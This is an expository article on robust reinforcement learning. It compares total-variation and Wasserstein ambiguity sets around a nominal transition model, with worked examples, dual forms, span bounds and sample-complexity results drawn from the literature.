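# Wasserstein and total-variation ambiguity sets in robust reinforcement learning: policy behaviour and sample complexity

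## Robust policies and the two ways of measuring model error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. It usually learns on a model of its environment, either a simulator or a table of probabilities estimated from records, and the model is never quite right. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every situation. Robust reinforcement learning allows for the model's error by looking for the policy whose worst result over a set of possible environments is best. The set usually contains every environment within a chosen distance of the model. Total variation distance measures how much probability has to move to turn one model into another, and the Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far it has to move. The choice of distance affects the resulting policy, as well as the computing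 time and data needed to find it.

### Planning with a model that may be wrong

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. In each period, the decision maker picks an action a in the current state s, and the next state s′ follows a probability distribution P(·|s,a) that depends only on s and a. The step earns a reward r(s,a,s′). A reward t periods from now has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of these weighted rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ). This bound is also the effective planning horizon, which is 10 periods at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

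For someone who knows the transition probabilities this is an old and tractable problem. The best attainable values solve the Bellman equation,

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ],

with the sum running over next states s′. Value iteration, the simplest form of dynamic programming, starts from any guess for v and applies the right-hand side over and over. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor γ, and the maximising actions at the end form an optimal policy.

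In practice the designer has only a nominal model, made up of estimated or simulated transition probabilities. Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, warned that the usual practice of treating the estimate as the truth can seriously degrade performance. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that a simulator can differ from a real mobile robot in mass, friction, sensor noise and floor terrain, among other things.

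*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example in which the loss from model error is easy to compute. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise; action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. The value of a policy is then γ/(1−γ²) times its chance of reaching the good state on each round. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is about 4.74. If the estimate of p is 0.6, the best policy for the nominal model always plays action 1, with a predicted value of 0.6 × 4.74 = 2.84. If p is really 0.4, the policy's value is only 1.89, while always playing action 2 would have given 2.84. The nominal policy also switches actions when the estimate crosses one half, so a tiny change in the data can reverse every decision.

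More data removes estimation error but not simulator error. If a simulator has the wrong friction, more runs only give a more precise estimate of that wrong value.

### The ambiguity set and the robust value

The robust approach replaces the single model with an ambiguity set 𝒫 (many papers call it the uncertainty set), which contains the transition models under which a policy must do well. The robust value of a policy is its expected total reward under the worst model in 𝒫, and the robust problem is to find the policy with the highest robust value. Papers often describe this as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and then an adversary, sometimes called nature, picks the model.

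In the three-state example, let 𝒫 contain every p within 0.2 of the estimate of 0.6, from 0.4 to 0.8. Always playing action 1 has a robust value of 1.89. Tossing a fair coin between the two actions reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, so its robust value is 2.37, the highest of any policy. If the estimate is correct, however, the coin-toss policy's value is about 0.47 lower than the nominal policy's.

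Grand-Clément traces robust decision processes back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory dates from the mid-2000s, with the work of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, later built the ambiguity set from an observed history of the process. The 2010 working version of that article explains that if the set contains the true parameters with probability at least 1−β, then with at least that confidence the policy does no worse in reality than its robust value. When a simulator is wrong in a way that the recorded data don't reveal, the data give no such β, and someone has to choose the set's radius by judgement.

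### Rectangularity

Even for one fixed policy, it is NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case return over a general convex ambiguity set falls below a threshold. Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. A fast method for this decision problem would also determine whether a graph has a tour through all its vertices, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

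Rectangularity removes the difficulty. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if every state-action pair has its own collection 𝒫(s,a) of possible next-state distributions, and every way of combining one distribution from each collection gives a member of 𝒫. The weaker s-rectangularity asks for this independence only between states; within a state, the distributions for different actions may depend on one another. With (s,a)-rectangularity the Bellman equation gains one minimum:

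v(s) = maxₐ min Σ P(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ],

where the minimum runs over the distributions P in 𝒫(s,a). Iyengar proved that this robust Bellman equation has a unique solution, that the solution is the best robust value, and that value iteration still shrinks errors by a factor γ per sweep. The minimisation inside it is what Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, call the inner problem. It comes up once for every state-action pair in every sweep, so its difficulty largely decides whether a given ambiguity set is practical. Under s-rectangularity the maximum runs over lotteries on actions, and the minimum over all the distributions out of s jointly.

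The product structure matters because the equation takes its minima one state at a time, and the result is a true worst case only if a single model in 𝒫 attains all of them. A rectangular set always contains such a model, because by definition it includes the model that combines the worst distributions from each state. Suppose instead that one unknown friction coefficient governs two states, and that high friction is worst in one and low friction is worst in the other. No single model has both, but the recursion combines them and can report a value lower than any possible model would give. Grand-Clément shows that, for a compact convex set, the robust Bellman recursion gives the best robust value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount if and only if the set is s-rectangular.

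In the three-state example, the set is s-rectangular when both actions share the same p, and the coin toss is safe because a bad p for one action is a good p for the other. In an (s,a)-rectangular version, each action has its own worst case, with a 0.4 chance of the good state under action 1 and a 0.2 chance under action 2. The coin toss then guarantees only 0.3 × 4.74 = 1.42. Always playing action 1 is best, at 1.89, so the robust policy is the same as the nominal one. Some of the caution that seems to come from the choice of distance can therefore come from the form of rectangularity. Most of the theory on total variation and Wasserstein sets, including the work of Xu and colleagues, uses the (s,a) form, for which some optimal policy is always deterministic.

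Iyengar also worried that rectangularity, taken literally, lets the adversary pick a different distribution every time the process returns to the same state and action, while in many applications the true probabilities are fixed but unknown. He proved that for stationary policies, which act the same way on every visit to a state, the worst case against a changing adversary equals the worst case against a fixed one. The two can differ when a policy has memory and the set is only s-rectangular and not convex. Suppose p in the example is fixed at either 0 or 1. A policy that tosses a coin to choose its first action, observes the resulting state, and then sticks to the action that leads to the good state has a robust value of about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy.

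### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

A ball around the nominal model consists, for each state-action pair, of all next-state distributions within a radius ρ of the nominal one. Researchers also build such balls from other measures, the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences among them. For two distributions μ and ν over the states, total variation is

TV(μ,ν) = ½ Σ |μ(s) − ν(s)|.

The total-variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn μ into ν. It includes a factor of one half because the sum counts each unit moved twice, once at the state it leaves and once at the state it enters. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no state in common.

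The Wasserstein distance needs one more ingredient, a ground distance d between states. A transport plan ω(x,y) says how much probability goes from state x to state y; its totals must match μ on one side and ν on the other. The order-p Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

Wₚ(μ,ν) = min Σ ω(x,y) d(x,y)ᵖ, the minimum running over all plans ω.

Xu and colleagues use this convention. Many texts take the p-th root of the result, so a radius of ρ without the root corresponds to ρ^(1/p) with it. The two conventions agree when p = 1.

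Suppose a robot should stop at a mark, and the possible next states lie 0, 1 and 10 metres past it. The nominal distribution μ = (1, 0, 0) has it stopping on the mark every time. Compare a one-in-ten risk of a short overshoot, ν₁ = (0.9, 0.1, 0), with a one-in-ten risk of a long one, ν₂ = (0.9, 0, 0.1). In total variation:

- TV(μ,ν₁) = ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1
- TV(μ,ν₂) = ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1

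In order-1 Wasserstein distance, with d in metres:

- W₁(μ,ν₁) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- W₁(μ,ν₂) = 0.1 × 10 = 1

At order 2 the costs are 0.1 and 10. Higher orders make long moves dearer still.

### The dual forms

Both distances can also be described using test functions. Each measures how much the average of a function f on the states can change between μ and ν. The two distances differ in which functions f they allow.

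For total variation the tests are all functions with values between 0 and 1:

TV(μ,ν) = max Σ f(s) [ μ(s) − ν(s) ], over f with 0 ≤ f ≤ 1.

The best f equals 1 wherever μ exceeds ν and 0 elsewhere, so the maximum is the total excess of μ over ν. Because both distributions sum to 1, this excess equals the total shortfall of μ below ν, and each is half the summed absolute difference. Adding a constant to f doesn't change the difference between its expected values under μ and ν, so f only needs a span (its largest value minus its smallest) of at most 1.

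For order-1 Wasserstein distance the tests are the functions with Lipschitz constant 1, those that change by no more than d(x,y) between any two states x and y:

W₁(μ,ν) = max Σ f(s) [ μ(s) − ν(s) ], over f with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x,y).

For any 1-Lipschitz test function f and any transport plan ω, the difference between the two averages is Σ ω(x,y) [f(x) − f(y)], which is at most the plan's cost, Σ ω(x,y) d(x,y). The difference therefore cannot exceed the minimum cost over all plans. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the best test function attains this minimum. On a finite space, the theorem is an instance of linear programming duality. In the robot example, the function f(s) = −s, where s is the distance past the mark, averages 0 under μ and −1 under ν₂, so the difference is 1, which equals W₁.

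These forms matter because, when the reward for the current step depends only on s and a, the inner problem concerns the average of a single function, the value v of the next state. If a model lies within total variation ρ of the nominal one, the expected next value can fall by at most ρ times the span of v. If it lies within W₁ distance ρ, the fall is at most ρ times the Lipschitz constant of v. A value function can easily have a large span and a small Lipschitz constant, or a small span and a large Lipschitz constant if a cliff edge separates two neighbouring states.

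### Converting one radius into another

If any two distinct states are at distance 1, a function has Lipschitz constant at most 1 exactly when its span is at most 1. The two distances then use the same test functions, so W₁ = TV. Total variation is thus a special case of Wasserstein distance in which the ground distance treats all mistakes as equally large.

On any finite state space the two can differ only within limits. Let d_min be the smallest distance between distinct states and d_max the largest. Every transport plan must move at least TV(μ,ν) of probability, and each unit that moves costs at least d_min, so W₁ is at least d_min × TV. Some plan moves exactly TV(μ,ν), leaving in place whatever the distributions have in common, and each unit costs at most d_max. Hence

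d_min × TV(μ,ν) ≤ W₁(μ,ν) ≤ d_max × TV(μ,ν),

and for order p the same holds with both distances raised to the power p. The robot example touches both ends. Its distances run from 1 to 10 metres, the short overshoot has W₁ equal to 1 × TV, and the long one has W₁ equal to 10 × TV.

A W₁ radius and a total-variation radius therefore cannot be compared until one is converted. Changing the unit of the robot's position from metres to centimetres multiplies every W₁ distance by 100 but leaves total variation unchanged. The inequalities guarantee that a total-variation ball of radius ρ fits inside a W₁ ball of radius d_max × ρ, and that a W₁ ball of radius ρ fits inside a total-variation ball of radius ρ/d_min. These conversions can be loose, and the second is nearly useless on a fine grid because d_min is tiny.

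In general, no rescaling of the radius makes the two balls equal. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 contains both overshoot models, while a W₁ ball of radius 0.1 metres contains only the short one. Widening the W₁ ball to 1 metre adds the long overshoot, but it also adds a model in which the robot misses the mark by a metre every time, which lies at total variation 1 from the nominal model. If an experiment gives both sets ρ = 0.1 and finds one policy more cautious, the sets' different sizes could explain the result as well as their different shapes.

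### Samples, and what "better behaved" can mean

To compare how much data the two sets require, theorists mostly assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns next-state samples from the nominal model for any state and action the learner chooses. The standard method draws N samples for each state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies to estimate the nominal model, builds the ambiguity set around that estimate and solves the robust Bellman equation. Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best robust value. The learner samples only from the nominal model at the centre of the set, not from the worst-case model, and the radius accounts for differences between the simulator and the real environment.

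For ordinary discounted problems, with no ambiguity set, the answer is known. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give it as about

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

samples in total, leaving out constants and logarithms, and credit it to earlier work by Azar and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. No method can do better by more than such factors. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 million samples, or 100,000 for each state-action pair. Halving ε multiplies the bill by four; moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand. Some papers, Xu and colleagues' among them, study problems with a fixed number H of steps and transition probabilities that may change from step to step. There H plays the part of 1/(1−γ), and the benchmark becomes SAH⁴/ε².

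One kind of robust policy can be better behaved than another in several ways. It can be less needlessly cautious, giving up little reward in likely environments. Nilim and El Ghaoui criticised sets that bound each transition probability by an interval because they can represent statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies. A policy can also be more stable, so that a small error in the model causes only a small loss. Finally, it can be easier to compute, which depends largely on the inner problem, or easier to learn from limited data, which sample complexity measures.

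Having one of these qualities does not guarantee the others. A total-variation ball of radius 1 contains every possible distribution, so its inner problem is trivial because the worst next state is the one with the lowest value. The nominal model has no effect on the policy, so no transition data are needed and no error in that model can change the policy. The policy is also as cautious as possible.

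## The case for total variation

A total-variation ambiguity set requires only a nominal model and a radius. It needs no ground distance, which helps when the states are diagnoses, fault codes or web pages and nobody has a convincing way to measure the distance between them.

Tzortzis, Charalambous and Charalambous (2014), in *Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity*, argue for total variation because it is general. Using a total-variation ball requires no assumptions about the structure of the system, which may be linear or non-linear, finite or countable. The ball also contains models that send the system to states the nominal model rules out. For example, a vehicle model fitted to a year of trouble-free driving assigns zero probability to a burst tyre. Balls built from relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) exclude every model in which the tyre can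 burst. Tzortzis and colleagues consider this a weakness because real systems often have more dimensions than their models. Their argument is weaker against Wasserstein balls, which also admit new states. But a Wasserstein ball allows a new state less probability the further away it is, while a total-variation ball allows it the full ρ at any distance.

The radius is also easy to interpret, because two distributions lie within total variation ρ of each other exactly when no event's probability differs between them by more than ρ. An engineer who believes that something outside the model happens on at most one step in a hundred can therefore set ρ = 0.01. Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance*, use this property in robot motion planning. Their planner must keep the probability of breaking a safety constraint within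 a tolerance under every noise distribution in the ball. They prove that this holds whenever the probability under the nominal model, plus ρ, is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% and a radius of 2%, the planner looks for a plan that breaks the constraint at most 3% of the time under the nominal model.

### The worst case step by step

Under total variation, the adversary solves the inner problem by moving at most ρ of probability, in three steps:

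1. Rank the next states by their value v.
2. Remove probability from the highest-valued state, then from the next highest, until the total removed is ρ.
3. Put all of it on the state with the lowest value, whether or not the nominal model can reach that state.

Moving probability from the highest-valued next states, in descending order, to the lowest-valued one lowers the expected value more than any other change within the total-variation ball.

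Suppose a delivery robot has four possible next states and ρ = 0.2.

| Next state | Value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of schedule | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| On schedule | 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Late | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Broken down | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The nominal average is 7.0 and the worst-case average is 5.2. The adversary has taken 0.1 from each of the two best states and given 0.2 to a breakdown that the nominal model thought impossible. The probability left in place is the worst 80% of the nominal distribution, half of it on schedule and half late, with an average value of 6.5. The worst case is therefore 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.2. In general,

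worst-case average = (1−ρ) × (average over the worst 1−ρ share of nominal outcomes) + ρ × min v.

In finance, the lower-tail average in this formula is called conditional value-at-risk, and Dixit and colleagues give the same expression for costs. Someone who trusted the nominal model completely but disliked risk in this way would rank the actions in the same order.

The fall from the nominal average equals ρ times the gap between the average of the best ρ share of outcomes and the lowest value anywhere, here 0.2 × (9 − 0) = 1.8. If the best state has at least ρ of the nominal probability, the fall is just ρ times the span of v. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives this version for small radii, and Tzortzis and colleagues build it into a Bellman equation with a penalty of γρ times the span at every step. (Both works use a radius twice as large as ρ.)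 For the robot, the span version gives 2.0, which is slightly too large because the robot is ahead of schedule only a tenth of the time.

### The contamination model

A close relative of the total-variation ball goes back to Peter Huber's work on robust statistics in the 1960s. In the contamination model, the next state follows the nominal distribution P with probability 1−ρ, and the adversary chooses it freely with probability ρ. The ambiguity set consists of all mixtures (1−ρ)P + ρq, where q can be any distribution. Its worst case is

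(1−ρ) × (nominal average) + ρ × min v,

which for the delivery robot is 0.8 × 7.0 = 5.6.

Total variation gave 5.2 because its adversary takes probability only from the best outcomes, while the contamination adversary must take it from all outcomes in proportion. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, note that the contamination set lies inside the total-variation ball of the same radius. Total variation is therefore the more conservative choice, since a larger set can only have a lower worst case, though they conclude the opposite. When the nominal model is deterministic, there is only one outcome to take probability from, and the two sets are identical.

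The contamination model is popular because it is easy to learn with. Wang and Zou adapted Q-learning, which updates its estimates of action values one observed step at a time and never stores a transition model. Their version weights the value of the observed next state by 1−ρ and the worst value in the current table by ρ. It converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same set and update.

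The drawback is that the term ρ × min v is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that the optimal robust policy is the optimal policy of an ordinary decision process with discount factor γ(1−ρ), and treats this as a sign of the model's limited usefulness. This kind of robustness therefore amounts to discounting future rewards more heavily. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891, and the weight on a reward 50 steps away falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

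### Why robust values stay close together

Total variation doesn't reduce exactly to a shorter horizon, because of the tail average, but it has a similar effect on values. Let M be the highest optimal robust value of any state and m the lowest, with rewards between 0 and 1. From any state and under any action, the adversary can put probability ρ on the state whose value is m. The remaining 1−ρ is worth at most M per unit, so the worst-case average next value is at most (1−ρ)M + ρm. The robust Bellman equation then gives

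M ≤ 1 + γ(1−ρ)M + γρm.

Moving the M terms to the left and subtracting (1−γ(1−ρ))m from both sides leaves

(M − m)(1 − γ(1−ρ)) ≤ 1 − (1−γ)m ≤ 1,

where the last step holds because no value is negative. The span of the optimal robust value is therefore at most

1 / (1 − γ(1−ρ)).

Shi and colleagues prove this as a step toward a slightly looser bound, and the argument also applies to the robust value of any fixed policy. Since γ is below 1, the bound is always less than 1/ρ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, it is about 9.2, while without robustness the span could reach 100.

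| Discount factor | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 |

In the last column, the bound less than doubles as the horizon grows a hundredfold, because the advantage of a good starting state is temporary. At each step, the adversary can send the system from any state to the worst one with probability ρ, which would happen after 1/ρ steps on average. Until then, a good starting state adds at most 1 per step to the reward compared with a bad one, so its total expected advantage is at most 1/ρ at any horizon.

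The bound limits only the differences between states' values, so all the values can be high if even the worst state is good. It also limits the penalty for robustness, since ρ times the span is always below 1, the largest single-step reward. Small spans also make estimation easier. Shi and colleagues use the bound to show that, up to logarithmic factors, learning a robust policy under total variation never takes more samples than ordinary learning.

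### Too pessimistic, and blind to nearby danger

The compression comes from letting the adversary move the agent to the worst state from anywhere, and critics object to this. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) gives the example of a drone in gusty air. The wind may push the drone in any direction, but only a short distance, while the usual ambiguity sets let it land anywhere in the state space in one step. A few absurd models can then determine the robust policy. With ρ = 0.1, the chance that the adversary moves the agent to the worst state at least once in 100 steps is above 99.99%, so a planner with γ = 0.99 treats this as practically certain within its horizon.

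Hwang and Hong also point to a less obvious fault of contamination sets, using a grid in which an agent walks past a cliff to reach a goal. A cell beside the cliff should carry a larger penalty for uncertainty than a cell far away, but under contamination the two penalties are almost the same, because both depend on the worst state in the whole grid. In the standard version of this grid, moves never fail under the nominal model, so the total-variation set is identical to the contamination set and has the same fault. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff. Each step has a negative reward, and a lower discount factor doesn't change which route is shortest, so an agent following the robust policy still walks along the edge.

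Randomness in the nominal model helps only a little. Under total variation, the penalty depends on an action's best outcomes and on the lowest value anywhere, and neither measures how close the danger is. Where Tzortzis and colleagues' span formula applies, the penalty is the same for every state and action. It then lowers all values equally, so the robust policy is the same as the nominal policy and only the value estimates are more pessimistic. The objection is therefore partly to excessive caution and partly to caution that doesn't affect behaviour.

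### What defenders can reply

The simplest answer to the objection that total variation is too cautious is to use a smaller radius. When ρ exceeds the permitted failure probability, no plan can pass the test used by Dixit and colleagues, so they recommend either reducing ρ or raising the tolerance. An engineer who expects one unmodelled failure in a thousand steps should use ρ = 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the span is then 91, close to the ordinary 100. A radius of zero is risky, because the worst-case performance of a non-robust policy can be as bad as that of a random one, as Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) prove in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. A small radius also fails to cover small errors that happen all the time, such as a robot slightly overshooting its mark on every run, because total variation does not account for their size.

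Restricting the support deals with the cliff more directly. Hwang and Hong keep the contamination model but let the adversary choose only among neighbouring states, those reachable in one step under the nominal model by some action. The formula then uses the lowest value among the neighbours, so the penalty is large beside the cliff and small far from it. If the system can jump to any state in one step under the nominal model, every state is a neighbour and the restricted set is the same as the original.

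This repair gives up two of the advantages claimed for total variation. The set no longer contains transitions that have zero probability under the nominal model, and including them was Tzortzis and colleagues' main argument for total variation. The bound on the span also no longer holds, because the adversary can't always reach the worst state. For example, if two rooms have no door between them and the reward per step is 1 in one room and 0 in the other, then with γ = 0.99 their values differ by 100 whatever ρ is. Another option is to limit how often the adversary may intervene. Grand-Clément covers such sets under the name "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", but they aren't rectangular, so the ordinary robust Bellman equation no longer applies.

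Defenders can also say that some real failures are abrupt. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the contamination model for systems that face random perturbations, adversarial attacks or outliers in the samples. A power cut, for example, stops a machine in one step, whatever state it was in. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a fail state of this kind, with value zero, and finds that robustness to contamination again means planning with a shorter horizon. If nothing the machine does changes the chance of a power cut, the uniform penalty is right, because the sensible response is to collect rewards sooner.

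This defence works only when the risk is about the same everywhere, which isn't true near a cliff. Panaganti and Kalathil mention that the radius may differ between state-action pairs, so a designer could set a larger ρ for moves along the edge. That would make the policy avoid the edge without any ground distance, but the designer would have to know beforehand which moves are dangerous.

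## The case for Wasserstein distance

Simulators are often slightly wrong on every step. Suppose a cart is 5% heavier than its simulator assumes. A push that moves the simulated cart 1 metre from rest moves the real one about 95 centimetres. If both carts move deterministically, their landing distributions don't overlap, so the total-variation distance between the two models is 1. A total-variation ball around the simulator can therefore include the real cart only if it includes every possible model. In order-1 Wasserstein distance, the error is about 5 centimetres, and a ball of that radius excludes models in which the cart regularly lands far from the simulated position.

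Noise narrows the gap between the two measures, but it also makes the total-variation distance depend on the noise level. Suppose the cart's landing points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the simulator is off by 2 centimetres on average. The total-variation distance is 0.68. If a better motor halves the standard deviation, this distance rises to 0.95, although the simulator's average error is unchanged. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is 2 centimetres in both cases.

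Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) note in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed Wasserstein budget lets a lot of probability move a short distance or a little probability move far. They think a modeller should expect both small systematic bias and rare large errors. In their view, a model that is often wrong by a large amount is useless, so there is no point in planning for that case. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of transferring a pick-and-place policy to a second robot arm with slightly different dynamics. The same command leads to slightly different next positions on the two arms, and the ambiguity set should include such differences.

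### How the adversary spends its budget

Under order-1 Wasserstein distance, the radius ρ is a transport budget. Moving probability m from state x to state y costs m × d(x,y) and lowers the expected value by m × [v(x) − v(y)]. The adversary solves the inner problem by looking for the largest fall in value per unit of distance:

1. For each next state in the nominal model, find the move with the steepest fall in value per unit of distance.
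2. Make the steepest of these moves first, then the next steepest, and so on. Probability that has already moved may go further if the extra fall is worth the extra distance.
3. Stop when the total cost reaches ρ, even if that means moving only part of a state's probability.

Suppose a walkway has positions from 0 to 10. Position 0 is a drop with value 0, and every other position has value 10. One action always lands the walker at position 1, and another always lands them at position 10. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 10% of the probability to position 0 in both cases. Both actions then have a worst-case value of 9, so the planner is indifferent between them.

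With an order-1 Wasserstein radius of 0.1, the adversary can still move 10% of the probability from position 1 into the drop, a distance of 1. From position 10 the distance is ten times as great, so it can move only 1%. The near landing is therefore worth 9 and the far landing 9.9, so the planner keeps away from the edge.

When an action's landing position is uncertain, the adversary first moves the probability closest to the edge. Suppose the action lands at position 1 with probability 0.04 and at position 2 otherwise. Moving the 0.04 over the edge uses 0.04 of the budget. The remaining 0.06 is enough to move another 0.03 from position 2, so the worst-case value is 0.93 × 10 = 9.3.

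Neighbouring positions are 1 apart, so every model in this Wasserstein ball also lies in the total-variation ball of radius 0.1. The Wasserstein planner is therefore never more pessimistic here than the total-variation planner. It avoids the edge because its set excludes the models in which a walker at position 10 often falls.

With continuous states, an error in the transition model can be treated as an error in the next state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to train a controller for Cart-Pole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023), the robot collects data in the ordinary way, then the algorithm replaces each recorded next state with a worse one nearby and learns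 from its value. The robot never visits the altered state, so training needs neither an adjustable simulator nor real disturbances. But because each next state gets only one replacement, the method cannot turn a single guaranteed landing point into several possible ones, as the walkway adversary does. It therefore suits problems where the landing points are already spread out.

### When a fall can happen anywhere

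Suppose that 10% of moves end in the drop wherever the walker was heading, perhaps because the walkway sometimes gives way. Both actions are then worth 9, which matches the total-variation estimate. The Wasserstein estimate of 9.9 for the far landing is too high because the true model lies outside the Wasserstein ball.

Covering this failure from position 10 requires a radius of 0.1 × 10 = 1. But a radius of 1 also lets the adversary move all the probability from position 1 into the drop. The far landing is now correctly valued at 9, while the near landing is valued at 0.

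The mistake reduces the reward when the near landing has some advantage. If the near landing gives an extra reward of 2, the true totals are 11 for the near landing and 9 for the far one. The total-variation planner chooses the near landing. The Wasserstein planner with a radius of 1 compares 2 with 9 and chooses the far landing, losing 2. With a radius of 0.1, it compares 11 with 9.9 and chooses correctly, but it still overestimates the far landing. No single Wasserstein radius gives the right value for both actions, because the chance of this failure doesn't depend on distance.

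### A penalty for steep value functions

The dual form of order-1 Wasserstein distance puts a lower limit on the worst case. If L is the Lipschitz constant of v, then

worst-case average ≥ nominal average − ρL.

In *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this inequality to justify treating the radius as a budget for lost value.

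The two sides are equal when the adversary can use its whole budget ρ on moves along which the value falls at the full rate L. On a finite state space, let D(x) be the distance from next state x to the furthest state y for which v(x) − v(y) = L × d(x,y), or 0 if no such state exists apart from x itself. Equality then holds exactly when ρ is no larger than the average of D under the nominal model. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the worst case that leads to the same inequality, because it is a maximum over multipliers on the distance constraint and a multiplier of L gives the right-hand side.

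On the walkway, L is 10 because the value falls by 10 between positions 1 and 0. For the near landing, D is 1, so the limit is exact for any radius up to 1. At a radius of 0.1, the limit is 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9, which matches the worst case. From position 10, the value falls by 10 over a distance of 10, a rate of only 1, so the worst case is 9.9. The limit is still 9 because it uses L = 10.

A planner that subtracts ρL from every action, instead of solving the inner problem, therefore values both landings at 9 and no longer favours avoiding the edge. More generally, suppose rewards depend only on the current state and action, every state-action pair has the same radius, and the limit is exact for all of them under the nominal optimal values. The robust Bellman equation then subtracts the same amount everywhere, and the nominal policy remains optimal. With these rewards and radii, the Wasserstein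 set can change behaviour only if the limit is loose for some actions. The span penalty under total variation can also hide differences between actions that would change the policy.

### The link with regularisation

In statistics, regularisation means adding a penalty to a fitting problem so that the fitted function doesn't fit noise in the data. It is often a form of robustness. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe an example from linear regression, in which an adversary may disturb the data on predictor i by up to cᵢ. Minimising the worst-case error is the same as minimising the ordinary error plus Σ cᵢ|βᵢ|, where βᵢ is the coefficient of predictor i. Each coefficient is a slope, and the same disturbance can increase the error more when the slope is steeper. The term ρL penalises steepness in the same way.

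Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the link to sequential decisions. They estimate one transition model from each of n recorded episodes and give each a weight of 1/n. Their Wasserstein ball, of radius α, consists of distributions over whole transition models, and a norm on these models serves as the ground distance. The robust value in their setting is the worst expected value over the distributions in the ball. For every policy and starting state they prove that

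robust value ≥ average value over the n estimated models − κα,

where κ depends on the policy and the starting state but is at most βγR/(1−γ)². Here R bounds the size of the rewards and β is a non-negative constant. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a rectangular set of transition models that is closed and convex. A second theorem gives a similar limit when the value function is linear in a set of features.

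The result gives a lower bound on a policy's robust value that is easy to compute. A designer evaluates the policy on each estimated model by ordinary methods and subtracts the largest possible penalty. Unlike the regression result, however, it is an inequality, and Derman and Mannor leave its tightness to later work. With β = 1, R = 1 and α = 0.01, the largest penalty is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where no value exceeds 10, but 99 at γ = 0.99, where no value exceeds 100.

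The theorem also gives little support to the argument from small displacements, because the norm compares tables of transition probabilities and need not reflect the distance between states. This version of the regulariser subtracts the largest possible penalty from every policy's average value, which makes the estimate more cautious but doesn't change the policies' ranking, so the same policy is chosen.

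### The effect of the order

The order p sets how quickly the weight on a move grows with distance. Moving one unit of probability from position x on the walkway into the drop has weight xᵖ, so the adversary can move ρ/xᵖ, or all the probability at x if that is less. The table shows the resulting values for ρ = 0.1.

| Certain landing at | Total variation | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
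| 2 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.8 | 9.96 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 |

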